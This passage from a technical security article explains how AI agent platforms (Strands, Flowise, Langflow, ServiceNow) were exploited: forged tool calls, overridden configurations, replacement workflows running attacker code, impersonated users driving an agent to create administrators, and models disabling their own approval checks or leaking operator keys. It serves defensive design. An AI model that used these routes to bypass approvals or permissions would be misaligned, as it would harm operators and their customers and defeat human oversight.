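The managed harness, by contrast, receives requests over a network, so their contents are known to come from a caller. It also stores the session, so callers don't need to send unfinished tool calls back. AWS could therefore reject these calls with little disruption to honest customers, and a single fix protected everyone. Customers could have filtered their own requests, but they could not change the loop that AWS ran for them.

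The fix covers only part of the validation. In its guide to the harness, AWS takes responsibility for validating the structure of requests but leaves customers to validate the content, which it compares to other services that accept data from authorised callers. Customers must also control who can set the model options and the sources of extra instructions, which the harness doesn't filter.

AWS also offers AgentCore Runtime, a plain hosting service on which operators run their own agent code. AWS says this service "provides no server-side protection" against forged tool calls. AWS can't easily provide any, since each operator decides what its requests look like. But an operator who moves an agent from the harness to this service loses a check and may not notice.

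Documentation is a weak safeguard here. Vulnerability scanners alert operators to catalogued flaws in particular versions, but according to trackr.live, the Strands shortcut had no CVE of its own and no fixed version as of early August. Trackr.live advises developers to search their code for a common pattern that reads a field called `prompt` and passes it to the agent without checking that it is a string. Tests with an honest client won't reveal the problem, because the code works normally in all of them.

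Strands could remove most of the risk by moving the ability to resume a saved conversation into a separate function. The ordinary function would then accept only new text. A developer could still call the wrong function, but would have to do so explicitly. Pydantic AI comes close to this design, because it cleans client input and trusts only the history that the developer supplies separately.

### Accept text and record the calls

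For the retailer, the first repair takes a few lines. The server takes one string from Dana and writes the message around it:

```
text = request["message"]
if text is not a string:
    refuse the request

history = load_history(conversation_number, verified_user)
history.add(role = "user", content = text)
run_agent(history)
```

Here `load_history` reads the retailer's own database and fails if the conversation belongs to someone else. Dana's request has no field for a tool call, so the server doesn't need to recognise every format one could take. The runtime must also never search Dana's text for tool calls, which Langroid did.

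Some agents need more than text from the client. The photo picker runs on Dana's phone, so the phone has to return a result. To handle this safely, the server can record the model's call before sending it out:

1. The model asks for `pick_photo`. The runtime stores the call with a new identifier, the conversation number and Dana's verified account.
2. The server sends the call to the phone and pauses the agent.
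3. The phone returns the identifier and the chosen photo.
4. The server looks for a waiting call with that identifier in Dana's conversation. If it finds one, it marks the call as finished and gives the result to the model.

The client never sends the call itself, so it can't change the tool or the arguments. A result has no effect if it matches no waiting call or duplicates one the server has already accepted.

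AWS's harness works in much the same way. AWS stores the model's call in the session and tells clients to send only the matching result.

The record proves that the model asked for a photo, but not that the photo is genuine. Dana could send a picture of somebody else's broken desk. Strands Agents warns that a forged result can misrepresent what a tool returned and influence the model's next step. The server should therefore trust a result from Dana's phone no more than a message Dana typed, and should run tools such as `get_order` itself.

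A record of calls also helps operators find misuse. trackr.live recommends an alert for any tool that ran without an earlier model turn in the same exchange. Its sample search compares only the first model turn with the first tool call, so it would miss a forged call later in the exchange. It would also raise false alarms if the log were missing a model turn. A runtime that looks up the stored call before running a tool avoids both problems and blocks a forged call instead of reporting it afterwards.

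### Check permission at the tool

The server must check a call against P(u), the set of actions that Dana may cause, even when its record shows that the model produced the call. Dana might persuade the model to request another customer's order, and the record would correctly attribute that call to the model.

Where this check runs matters as much as what it checks. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a fixed rule outside the agent that applies before a tool runs, "regardless of how the agent arrived at the call". A check inside `file_return`, or in a gateway that is the only route to it, would have covered forged calls too. Pydantic AI's hooks missed these calls because they were attached to the model turn. A check covers only the calls that pass through it, so AWS's gateway rules protect only the tools that an operator serves through the gateway.

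The tool also needs the user's identity. The harness can pass this on when the caller presents a login token, but AWS warns that it does not do so when the caller uses AWS credentials. A retailer might well choose AWS credentials to keep the public away from the harness. Its tools would then receive the same caller identity for every customer, and `get_order` could not check whether order 5512 was Dana's. The retailer would have to send the verified customer number to the tools by another route that neither Dana nor the model could change.

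If every tool applies P(u) correctly, a forged call can't do anything the operator has forbidden. A useful test for each tool is whether the operator would let the customer call it directly. For example, the retailer could safely put `get_order` behind a button in the app, provided it returns only the customer's own orders.

`file_return` might fail this test even with a good permission check. P(u) lets Dana return a recent purchase, but the retailer may want the agent to look at a photo and ask how the leg broke. A forged call would skip both steps and still get the refund. Recording the model's calls prevents this, so it is worth doing even when permissions are sound. But if a step must never be skipped, the retailer should add it to the rule, for example by having `file_return` refuse any damage claim without a stored photo.

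### Bind approval to one call

The retailer may want a person to approve some actions. AWS advises operators to put this review in the software that carries out the action, because a prompt instruction to ask first works only if the model obeys it. AWS also suggests pausing the agent until a person responds, setting a time limit, and planning for what happens if nobody responds in time.

An approval is useful only if the action that runs is the one the person saw. The Google flaw, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail*, let an attacker who could add events to the session history forge a confirmation and run an unauthorised tool. The software did not check that the tool belonged to the agent. According to trackr.live, it also did not check whether the tool needed confirmation or whether its name and arguments matched the recorded call, so an attacker could use approval for one action to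 run another.

The retailer can avoid this by keeping the details out of the approval message:

1. The model asks to return order 5512 for 240 euros. The runtime stores this call under a random number and pauses.
2. The server shows the stored call to an employee, next to the price and delivery date from the retailer's own records.
3. The employee, logged in with a staff account, approves that number.
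4. The runtime loads the stored call, checks P(u) again, runs the call once and marks the approval as used.

The approval carries no amount or order number, so an attacker has nothing to change. The second permission check is necessary because the facts may have changed during the wait. For example, another employee might already have refunded the desk. The approving employee also needs to see the retailer's records, since a summary written by the agent could repeat a false story from Dana.

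The approval step must be outside the control of whoever it is meant to restrain. Strands Agents' package of ready-made tools includes a shell tool that asks the operator for approval before it runs a command. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* explains that the model could turn this request off through one of the tool's settings, so malicious text could lead the model to disable the check on its own command. Later in August, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) disclosed that approval could also be bypassed in the package's tool for running Python code.

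For the same reason, the client can't serve as a safeguard against itself. If the retailer's app asks Dana to confirm a refund, a dishonest Dana will confirm it. Dana could also skip the app and write the confirmation into a request, for example in AG-UI's `resume` field. Binding the confirmation to a stored call shows that Dana agreed to that particular refund, but not that the retailer should pay it.

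Dana's confirmation is still useful when the threat comes from someone else, such as a malicious reviewer. But to protect itself from Dana, the retailer needs an employee or a fixed rule to decide. Employees can't review every low-value return, so P(u) could allow those automatically and send the rest to staff.

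## Flowise and Langflow: when the request can change the agent's configuration

A check on tool calls protects an agent only if the client can't change the software that performs the check. Researchers found that an API request could change that software in Flowise and Langflow, two open-source programs for building agents. In the worst cases, the request could supply code for the server to run.

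Flowise and Langflow are visual builders in which a developer draws a workflow as connected boxes. Each box (a node or component) does one job, such as calling a model, searching documents or running a tool. The developer can publish the workflow without writing a server. Flowise's *Introduction* lists an API and an embedded chatbot among its features, and Langflow offers similar ones. According to Flowise's *Nivel de Chatflow*, a new workflow is public by default, so anyone who knows its ID can run it until the developer assigns it an API key.

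If the furniture retailer built its returns agent this way, the workflow would contain the system prompt, the choice of model and the tools. The builder stores these as data, so unless the server keeps them separate from the data in an API request, a client can send a replacement for any part of the workflow.

### Mass assignment

Web developers have made a similar mistake for a long time. Suppose the retailer's website has a form on which Dana can change a name and phone number, and the server handles it like this:

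```
customer = load_customer(verified_user)
copy every field of the request into customer
save(customer)
```

The form sends only the two expected fields, so every test with the form succeeds. But the customer record also contains Dana's store credit, and a request written by hand could include a `store_credit` field, which the server would also copy. This flaw is called mass assignment. It occurs when a server copies request fields into an internal object without an allowlist of the fields a client may set.

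Developers write such code to save work, since the server accepts new form fields without any change to its code. For the same reason, clients can set an internal field as soon as someone adds it to the record.

The same mistake can do more damage in an agent than on a profile page, because an agent's internal objects can include its instructions, its tools and the current conversation's ID.

### Flowise's `overrideConfig`

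A request to a Flowise workflow contains a question and, optionally, an `overrideConfig` object that changes the workflow's settings for that run. The examples in Flowise's *Prediction* use it to set a session ID, the model's temperature, the maximum reply length and even the system message. This is useful when the operator's own server sends the requests. For example, a company could serve several shops with one workflow and give each shop its own instructions.

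Flowise originally accepted these changes from anyone who could call the workflow. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-5cph-wvm9-45gj* (21 November 2024) acknowledges that the feature was intentional but calls it a major vulnerability. A caller could rewrite the prompts, read the server's variables and make the server send requests to other addresses. The caller could also run code in a sandbox, which is meant to restrict what code can reach, and then escape from it. GitLab describes the problems as "self-targeted" because the changes did not carry over to other users, but they still exposed the operator's server and business.

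Version 2.1.4 turned the feature off by default. Flowise's *v2.1.4 Migration Guide* tells developers who still need it to turn on each setting that callers may change. This allowlist was the right kind of fix.

The flaw had no CVE number until June 2026, nineteen months later, when *CVE-2024-58351* (2026) appeared in the catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Until then, a scanner that searched only for CVE numbers would have missed it.

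### An exception that skipped the allowlist

The new allowlist had an exception for files. GCVE's *GHSA-CVRR-QHGW-2MM6* (2026), an advisory published on 16 April 2026, explains how Flowise handled each setting in `overrideConfig`:

1. If the value contained a marker for a stored file, Flowise accepted the setting.
2. Otherwise, Flowise accepted the setting only if the developer had turned it on.

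Flowise looked for the marker anywhere in the value, although a real file reference begins with it. It also didn't check that the setting accepts a file. A caller could therefore add the marker to the value of any setting, and Flowise would skip step 2.

The most dangerous setting belonged to a node that starts a separate program to give the agent tools through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools). A caller who could change this node's configuration could change the program's environment variables, the named values it reads when it starts. Flowise blocked changes to three variables as dangerous, but its list omitted another that can make a program load extra code. An attacker could use that variable to run commands with full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment in which Flowise was running.

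The attack worked only if the workflow was public, contained an MCP node and had overrides switched on. Overrides are off by default, but GCVE notes that operators have ordinary reasons to enable them, such as giving each user a separate session ID. An operator who allowed callers to change only the session ID would have exposed every other setting as well. Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.0.

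### Two copies outside the check

On 4 August 2026, a third advisory described two places where Flowise copied `overrideConfig` without consulting the allowlist at all. DevGuard's *GHSA-6vh2-wg4h-4vwj* (2026) traces the flaw to code that worked roughly like this:

```
run = {
  chat_id:    (from the server),
  session_id: (from the server),
  history:    (from the server),
  then every field in the client's overrideConfig
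}
```

When two fields have the same name, the later one replaces the earlier. A caller could therefore overwrite any of the server's values, or add new ones, even if the operator had left overrides off. GitLab's *CVE-2026-69258* (2026) classifies the flaw as a form of mass assignment.

A caller who knew another customer's chat ID could put it in the request, and Flowise would load that customer's conversation for the model to read. The caller could then ask what the customer had discussed, or add messages that would affect the customer's next visit. A caller could also replace the conversation history with an invented one that included system messages.

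A workflow can also insert values from this object into a web address, a database query or a file path. If the retailer's workflow looked up orders by session ID, Dana could have seen another customer's orders by changing the ID.

The 2024 repair protected the function that changes individual nodes' settings, and the April flaw was in an exception within that function. The two copies were elsewhere in the code. DevGuard concludes that Flowise's developers had meant to put all use of `overrideConfig` behind the same switch but missed these copies. They could have avoided this by deleting the field as soon as a request arrived, unless the operator had turned overrides on, which would also have left nothing for later code to copy.

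Flowise fixed the flaw in version 3.1.3. An operator who had installed 3.1.0 in April to stop the earlier attack was still vulnerable.

The advisory suggests removing both copies and never letting a caller override the session ID. That conflicts with Flowise's documentation, which tells developers to continue a conversation by sending the session ID in `overrideConfig`. The operator can resolve the conflict by having a trusted server choose the ID.

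### Langflow accepted a replacement workflow

Langflow's flaw was simpler and more serious. Its components contain Python code, and running that code is the program's main job. A developer can also share a workflow through a public link, which lets visitors use it without logging in. When a visitor opened the link, the server's public endpoint was supposed to run the stored workflow. In practice it did this:

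```
if the request contains a workflow:
    build that workflow
otherwise:
    load the stored workflow and build it
```

A visitor could therefore send a different workflow with their own code in its components. According to GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), Langflow ran this code without a sandbox while building the workflow. The attacker's code had the same access as Langflow itself. A rule against large refunds in the stored workflow would have had no effect, because the server never loaded that workflow. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

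Levin (2026), in *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, described the same fault on 10 February, five weeks before the advisory. (RCE is remote code execution, or running code on somebody else's server.) Levin had locked the test workflow against editing, but the lock protected only the stored copy. Levin adds that ordinary security scanners are little help with Langflow because they flag places where a program runs code supplied by a user, which Langflow is supposed to do for users who have logged in. The error was that people who had not logged in could reach the same code.

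The advisory recommends deleting the `data` field, which carried the replacement workflow, so that the endpoint can only load a workflow from the database. Visitors could still send their chat messages. Langflow had fixed an earlier code execution flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login on the affected endpoint, but that repair would not have been acceptable here because this endpoint was meant to serve people without accounts.

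### Attacks and a false repair

The advisory appeared on 17 March 2026. Within hours, the security company Sysdig put decoy Langflow servers on the internet. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attack on them came the next day, 20 hours after the advisory. Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six addresses. Four of these sent identical automated probes and probably belonged to one operator. Other attackers looked for databases and configuration files and copied the server's environment variables, where Langflow installations commonly keep passwords and API keys.

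Sysdig concludes that the attackers worked directly from the advisory, because it found no public attack code at the time. But Levin had published an outline of the request in February, so the attackers may have had much longer than 20 hours to prepare. Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory, so the decoys could not have recorded an earlier attack. The 20 hours are therefore best read as the most time operators had before attacks began.

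On 25 March, the US agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. NVD gives 8 April as the deadline for federal agencies to protect their systems or stop using Langflow.

Langflow's release notes and several vulnerability databases listed version 1.8.2 as fixed. On 26 March, Engelberg and Ouzan (2026) reported in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017* that they could not find the fix in that version's code and that a published attack still worked against it. Langflow's maintainers confirmed that the first fixed version would be 1.9.0, which they had not yet released. The attack failed against a preview build, so Engelberg and Ouzan advised operators to install that instead. Penligent gives 14 April as the release date of 1.9.0, four weeks after the advisory and six days after CISA's deadline.

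Averlon's *CVE-2026-48519* describes visitors supplying code through the same endpoint but names 1.9.2 as the first fixed version. Either the first repair was incomplete or the catalogue lists the same flaw twice. Later flaws make both versions unsafe to use, so an operator does not need to know which explanation is correct.

### Filters, allowlists and removing the field

A developer can fix a dangerous field by filtering out forbidden values, accepting only values on an allowlist, or removing the field.

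To write a reliable filter, a developer has to know every dangerous value and keep up with new ones. Flowise's list of three environment variables was incomplete, and Langflow's filters have repeatedly had gaps. After the March attacks, the same public endpoint had a check that refused workflows containing components able to run code. IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), a bulletin of 14 July, reports that the list of forbidden components left out several agents that run code. Langflow fixed this in version 1.10.2. IBM's *Incomplete Security Scanner Blocklist Enables Network-Based Code Execution* describes a scanner that stopped code from starting other programs but let it open network connections, and then reported the code as validated.

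An allowlist is safer because a forgotten entry causes a refusal. If a developer adds a component and forgets to list it, a customer may complain, but an attacker gains nothing. The developer still has to make sure that each permitted field is harmless whatever value a client sends. A retailer that let callers change `temperature` would risk some odd replies, but one that let them change `llmMessages`, Flowise's field for the system message, would let Dana write the agent's instructions.

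Langflow now offers an allowlist for tweaks, its term for changes to component settings for a single run. By default, callers can change almost any field other than code and some privileged settings. Langflow's *Restrict API tweaks* describes a stricter policy called `declared`, under which the server refuses a request that changes any field the developer hasn't marked. However, if the developer marks no fields, `declared` behaves like the permissive default. A retailer that wanted to block all changes might reasonably leave every field unmarked, but it would instead need a separate policy called `off`.

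Developers can place Langflow's chat widget on a public web page. Langflow recommends giving the widget an API key so that it has permission to run the workflow. A visitor can find that key with the browser's developer tools and use it to send requests directly, with any tweaks the policy permits.

Filters and allowlists also have to cover every route to the code they protect. On 24 August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* disclosed that Langflow's check on public workflows did not cover a separate endpoint through which other agents could call a workflow. Four days later, IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* (2026) reported a similar gap in a setting that lets only administrators add custom code. One endpoint enforced the setting, but another accepted the same code from any logged-in user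 as part of a workflow.

Removing the field requires the least knowledge from developers, because they don't have to decide which values are dangerous. They do have to find all the code that reads the field and support its legitimate uses another way. For `overrideConfig`, the server can safely take over most of these uses. It can look up a customer's name and preferences from the verified account, choose the configuration for each shop, and assign customers to different versions of a prompt in a test.

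An operator can't remove the field when the product depends on it. Langflow's editor has to accept code from developers, so the operator must rely on permissions and a sandbox there. But the retailer's customers never need to send a workflow, so the operator can remove the field for them.

### A stricter request for the retailer

The retailer can limit what Dana's app sends with a strict schema, a description of the permitted request that software checks before anything else reads it. This one uses JSON Schema, a common standard for the purpose:

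```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "message":      { "type": "string",
                      "minLength": 1, "maxLength": 4000 },
    "language":     { "enum": ["en", "de", "fr"] },
    "conversation": { "type": "string",
                      "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{32}$" }
  },
  "required": ["message"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last setting makes the server reject any field the schema doesn't name. It is easy to forget because JSON Schema allows unknown fields by default. Without it, a request with an extra `tools` field would pass the check, and any later code that copied the whole request would copy that field too.

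The server could silently drop unknown fields instead. That is equally safe if all later code uses the cleaned copy, but refusing the request lets the retailer's developers see their own mistakes and leaves a record when someone is testing the API for weaknesses. If the server refuses unknown fields, the retailer must update it before releasing an app that sends a new field, or the app's requests will fail.

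The schema must also contain no open-ended objects. A strict check on only the outer fields of a Flowise request would have accepted `overrideConfig`, which is a documented field, along with everything inside it. The same rule applies to AG-UI's `state` and `forwardedProps`. If the retailer needs a nested object, the schema must list that object's fields and reject any others.

After the check, the server builds the internal object one field at a time:

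```
run = {
  user:         verified_user,
  conversation: load_or_create(request.conversation, verified_user),
  message:      request.message,
  language:     request.language or "en",
  model:        RETURNS_MODEL,
  tools:        RETURNS_TOOLS
}
```

The names in capitals are constants in the retailer's code. The code never copies the whole request, so clients can't set a new internal field until a developer writes a line that exposes it. The `load_or_create` function still has to check who owns the conversation, because the schema can check only that the number has the right form.

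The retailer could keep using Flowise or Langflow behind this server. For each message from Dana, the server would write a new request containing the message and a session ID that the server chose. It should always include the ID because Langflow otherwise uses the workflow's own ID, which could give two customers the same session ID. The network should accept connections to Flowise or Langflow only from this server. Dana would then have no way to send `overrideConfig`, tweaks or a replacement workflow, even by exploiting undiscovered flaws in those features.

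### When code runs anyway

Some agents have to run code. The retailer might want one that writes a short program to analyse a sales spreadsheet, for example. A server can also run an attacker's code because a check has failed. In either case, a sandbox limits the damage by restricting the files, network addresses and credentials the code can use.

Without a sandbox, code supplied by a client can defeat the rest of the design. The runtime enforces P(u), the set of actions Dana may cause, by checking each tool call. Code running inside the runtime's own process can act without making a tool call. It can read the database password and connect to the database directly, or change the check itself. An attacker who exploited CVE-2026-33017 had this kind of access and could also make it last. IBM's *Unauthenticated Server-Side RCE via PythonCodeStructuredTool in Public Flows* (2026) describes a later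 flaw that also allowed lasting access. A visitor could change the code stored in a public workflow, and Langflow would run the changed code whenever anyone else built that workflow.

The strength of the barrier depends on how the sandbox works. In 2024, Flowise relied on vm2, a library that tried to contain untrusted JavaScript within the same process as the host program. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-5cph-wvm9-45gj flowise* (2024) recommends removing vm2 and quotes the vm2 author's view that "fixing the vulnerability seems impossible". The suggested replacement, isolated-vm, runs the code in a separate instance of the JavaScript engine. A separate virtual machine isolates the code more strongly, but uses more memory and takes longer to start.

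What the operator leaves inside the sandbox matters just as much. In the April attack on Flowise, commands ran inside a container, which gave the rest of the machine some protection. But Flowise, its secrets and its users' data were in the same container, so the attacker could reach them without escaping. The container could also connect to the operator's internal network.

For the spreadsheet agent, the retailer should start a new virtual machine for each run and give it only the spreadsheet. The machine should have no passwords, keys or network access, and the runtime should delete it when the program finishes or exceeds a time limit. If the program needs more data, it should request it through the runtime, which applies the same permission check as for any other tool call.

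Dana's returns agent needs only its three tools, so the retailer should leave code execution out of it entirely.

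## ServiceNow: when the request says who the user is and which agent to run

Every rule about what a user may do depends on knowing who the user is. The furniture retailer could look up Dana's permissions correctly and still pay a refund to a stranger if its server let the stranger claim to be Dana. Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run IT support, human resources and other internal services. In October 2025, a security researcher discovered that an outsider could impersonate any ServiceNow user with little more than an email address, then run an AI agent as that person.

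### How chat messages reached ServiceNow

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matched an employee's message to a topic, a workflow for one task such as resetting a password or filing a support ticket. The topic's developer decided every path through it in advance.

Employees often want to ask for help in a chat service such as Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The Virtual Agent API makes this possible. ServiceNow's *Exploring Virtual Agent API* (2026) describes the route a message takes:

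1. The employee writes to the chat service, or to another company's bot.
2. That service sends the message to ServiceNow's API.
3. ServiceNow authenticates the request and passes it to Virtual Agent or to a human support worker.
4. ServiceNow sends the answer to the outside service, at an address that an administrator configured earlier.
5. The outside service shows the answer to the employee.

In step 3, ServiceNow has to identify both the calling service and the employee who wrote the message. Each outside service has a record in ServiceNow called a provider, which can hold a fixed secret that works as the service's password. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains in a developer guide that once the provider has authenticated, ServiceNow can use an email address in the request to link the user to a ServiceNow profile. This auto-linking spares employees from connecting their accounts by hand.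 Without linking, conversations take place in a guest mode, according to ServiceNow's *Supported Virtual Agent and Agent Chat features for custom chat integrations*.

This arrangement is reasonable when the outside service is trustworthy. Slack, for example, has already logged the employee in, so it can vouch for the email address. But anyone who holds the provider's secret can vouch for any user, and requiring the email address adds no protection because colleagues, customers and strangers may know it.

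ServiceNow later added AI agents, under the name Now Assist, and created new providers so that outside bots and agents could reach them through the same API.

### Four decisions that combined

The researcher was Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security products for business software. Costello named the attack BodySnatcher, and it appears in the CVE catalogue as CVE-2025-12420. The attack depended on four design decisions.

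The new providers had the same secret in every ServiceNow installation. Anyone who learned it from one customer's system could use it against any other customer whose providers were active. The secret gave no special privileges by itself, because ServiceNow still treated the caller as an unknown outsider.

The providers also linked accounts by email address alone, with no second proof of identity such as a code from the employee's phone. A caller with the secret could therefore give any employee's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the rest of the conversation as coming from that employee.

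AppOmni considers the risk from these two flaws alone "relatively minimal". The worst use Costello found was messaging a human support worker under a trusted colleague's name, perhaps to ask for a new account. The answer would go to the address the administrator had configured, so the attacker couldn't read it or continue the conversation. The support worker might also become suspicious.

The third decision gave the attacker an AI agent to use instead. ServiceNow had a separate API for other organisations' agents, and callers needed a ServiceNow account to use it. This API translated each request into the Virtual Agent format and put it in the Virtual Agent queue. The translated request named an internal topic that started AI agents and gave the identifier of the agent to start. An outsider could write a request in the translated form and send it straight to the Virtual Agent API, which fed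 the same queue but didn't require an account.

According to AppOmni, a user with the necessary permissions could run any active agent, even if no administrator had deployed it to a chat channel. An attacker who impersonated an administrator had those permissions. Customers generally believed that, outside testing, nobody could run an agent before it was deployed to a channel.

Finally, ServiceNow installed an example agent, with the same identifier each time, for every customer of its AI agents application. The agent had a tool that could create a record in any table. ServiceNow keeps user accounts and their roles in tables too, so the agent could create an administrator. Costello had the agent create an account and give it the administrator role, then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

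The tool asked for confirmation before each change. The question went to the configured address, where Costello's simulated attacker couldn't see it, but the attacker could wait a few seconds and then tell the agent to proceed. ServiceNow accepted this as the administrator's answer. Requiring the answer to include a random number from the question, as the retailer's refund approvals do, would have stopped this attacker but not one who could read the replies, so a separate login for the approver is safer still.

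The permission rules could have worked perfectly. The goal A(u, x) ⊆ P(u) assumes that the server has verified the user u, but here the server took u from x, the client's input. A caller who can choose u can do anything in the union of P(u) over all users, which includes everything an administrator may do. If the caller names an administrator, a check on each tool call would look up the administrator's permissions and approve the call.

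### Disclosure and repair

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the providers' secret and removing the example agent. It updated most of the installations it hosts and gave patches to partners and to customers who run their own. The Hacker News (2026) lists the first fixed versions as 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API.

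The public learned of the flaw on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow's entry in the catalogue, published by MITRE (2026), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and says that an outsider could "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform". This agrees with AppOmni's description, since an administrator is entitled to create administrators. AppOmni also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability anyone had found. That ranking deserves some scepticism, because the same article advertises an AppOmni product for protecting ServiceNow agents.

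ServiceNow said in its advisory, as quoted by Red Hot Cyber, that it "is not aware of any instances of this issue being exploited against customer instances". The US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation on 14 January. However, Costello told TechInformed that investigators can't tell from conversation logs whether someone impersonated the user. They would have to notice other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address or a new administrator with an outside email address. The lack of known attacks is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't prove that none occurred.

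AppOmni warns that the repair removed this attack chain, but that customers may have copied the same pattern in their own integrations. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a provider links an account. An administrator must select this option in ServiceNow and also make sure that the script that links the accounts contains the code to carry out the check. AppOmni rejects the alternative of making everyone log in through their company's central login system, because the attacker could have told the agent to enable another way of logging in or to create an API that required no login.

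### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their authority on behalf of outsiders long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which gave the problem its name, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company that sold time on shared computers.

The compiler collected statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging information. The company kept its billing records in the same directory, and one user gave the billing file's name. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

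Hardy traces this to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each file. It should have opened the statistics file with the company's authority and the debugging file with the user's.

Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add each new one to a list. It could refuse to write anywhere in the directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. The company added a way for the compiler to state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging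 file instead of the file's name. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so couldn't give one to the compiler.

In ServiceNow's case, the confused deputy was the account-linking code. It had the authority to start a conversation as any employee, and an outsider could choose which one. The agent that created the new administrator was arguably less confused, because as far as it could tell, it was working for a real administrator.

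### CVE-2026-19111: the model names the tenant

A server can verify the user correctly and then ignore the result. AWS disclosed a flaw of this kind in its Strands Agents Tools package on 6 August 2026. Three of the tools let an agent store memories, which are notes it can consult in later conversations. One agent often serves many tenants, meaning customers whose data must stay separate. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026), the tools kept tenants apart only by a label called a namespace, which the model could set as an argument in the tool call.

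If the retailer had used one of these tools, the agent might have stored Dana's memories under her customer number. Another customer could then have logged in to their own account and persuaded the model to search under Dana's number, and the tool would have returned whatever the agent had noted about her. The other customer could also have changed or deleted Dana's memories or added false ones. False memories are a particular problem because the agent would read them in Dana's next conversation, so a client could put text into a conversation it could never join.

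INCIBE's *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10, or 8.1 on an older version of the scale. Version 0.8.3 fixed the flaw. AWS told operators who couldn't upgrade to use these tools only where every request belongs to one fixed namespace. Its bulletin doesn't describe the fix, but Callahan (2026) reports in *AWS Strands Agents Tools Received Four CVEs in 23 Days* that the tools no longer take the namespace as an argument and had previously checked only its format.

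One of the three tools had a related flaw that resembles Hardy's compiler even more closely. AWS's *CVE-2026-15746* (2026) explains that the model could set both the address of the memory database and the key for logging in to it. If the call left out the key, the tool used the operator's, according to Callahan. A malicious prompt could therefore supply the attacker's address and no key, and the tool would send the operator's key to the attacker. As with the billing file, one party supplied the address and another supplied the authority.

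AWS's managed memory service now offers a safer arrangement for operators with many tenants. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (AWS, 2026) describes how the developer defines a variable, such as the tenant, and the application supplies its value through an API when it records an event. The service then builds the namespace without using the model. This works only if the application takes the tenant from the verified login, because copying it from a field in the client's request would leave the same flaw in a different part of the system.

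### Taking identity from the session

The two cases support the rule that the user, the tenant and the list of agents the user may run must come from the authenticated session, never from message text or model output. A session here is the server's record of a login, which the server creates after it verifies the user's token.

The rule is easiest to see in the arguments of a tool. Here are two ways the retailer could define its returns tool:

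```
# Version 1: the model supplies every argument
file_return(customer_id, order_number, amount, refund_card)

# Version 2: the runtime supplies session;
#            the model supplies the other two
file_return(session, order_number, reason)
```

Adding a check to version 1 that the order belongs to the customer would not stop an attacker who knows that order 7310 belongs to customer C-4419. The attacker can have the model supply both values, and they will match. The check should instead compare one of these values with information the server holds independently of the model's input.

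In version 2, the model's description of the tool lists only the order number and the reason. The runtime adds the session just before it runs the function, which could begin like this:

```
order = find_order(order_number, owner = session.user)
if order is missing or not returnable:
    refuse
refund(order.price_paid, order.original_card)
```

The model can still request order 7310, but the search covers only Dana's orders and finds nothing. The arguments also no longer include the amount or the card, because the retailer's records already contain them. If the agent should greet Dana by name, the runtime can put the name in the system prompt. A client who got the model to use a different name would change only the greeting, because no tool reads the name from the conversation.

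The retailer could go further and use Hardy's idea. The runtime would show the model a numbered list of Dana's recent orders and accept only a position in that list. Position 2 would both identify an order and show that Dana may use it, since the runtime put only Dana's orders there. The model could not even refer to a stranger's order. The disadvantage is that Dana could not type an old order number from a receipt unless the runtime looked it up first.

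Agent frameworks increasingly support hidden arguments of this kind. In PraisonAI, a small Python framework, a developer marks an argument as injected, and the framework fills it in and leaves it out of the description that the model reads. The TypeScript version of Strands Agents has a similar feature, an object that carries details such as the user ID to every tool during one run. Tools can change this object, and the changes carry over to later tools. A tool that saved model output under the wrong name could therefore replace the verified user, so the retailer should keep the identity in a read-only object.

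Some agents need the customer number, such as one for the retailer's support desk, where each employee helps many customers. The runtime should then take the employee's identity from the session and open the customer's case only if the retailer's records show that it is assigned to that employee.

The server should treat the choice of agent in the same way. If the retailer also had an agent that corrected stock levels, Dana's app should not be able to start it by sending that agent's identifier. Each public address on the server could start one fixed agent, or the server could look up which agents Dana may run. ServiceNow's experience suggests putting this check in the code that starts the agent, so it covers every API.

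### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. CVE-2025-12420 is catalogued under a category for programs that run with unnecessary privileges, even though the attack began with a false identity. The category describes the example agent well. If that agent had only been able to file support tickets, a stranger impersonating an administrator could have used it only for that.

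An agent therefore needs a limit of its own as well as the user's limit. Write G(a) for the set of actions the operator has granted to agent a. When the agent works for user u, the runtime should permit only

P(u) ∩ G(a),

the actions that are in both sets. ServiceNow's example agent could create any record, so its G(a) removed very little, and almost everything depended on the user's identity being genuine. The retailer's returns agent should be unable to change product prices even when the retailer's chief executive is using it.

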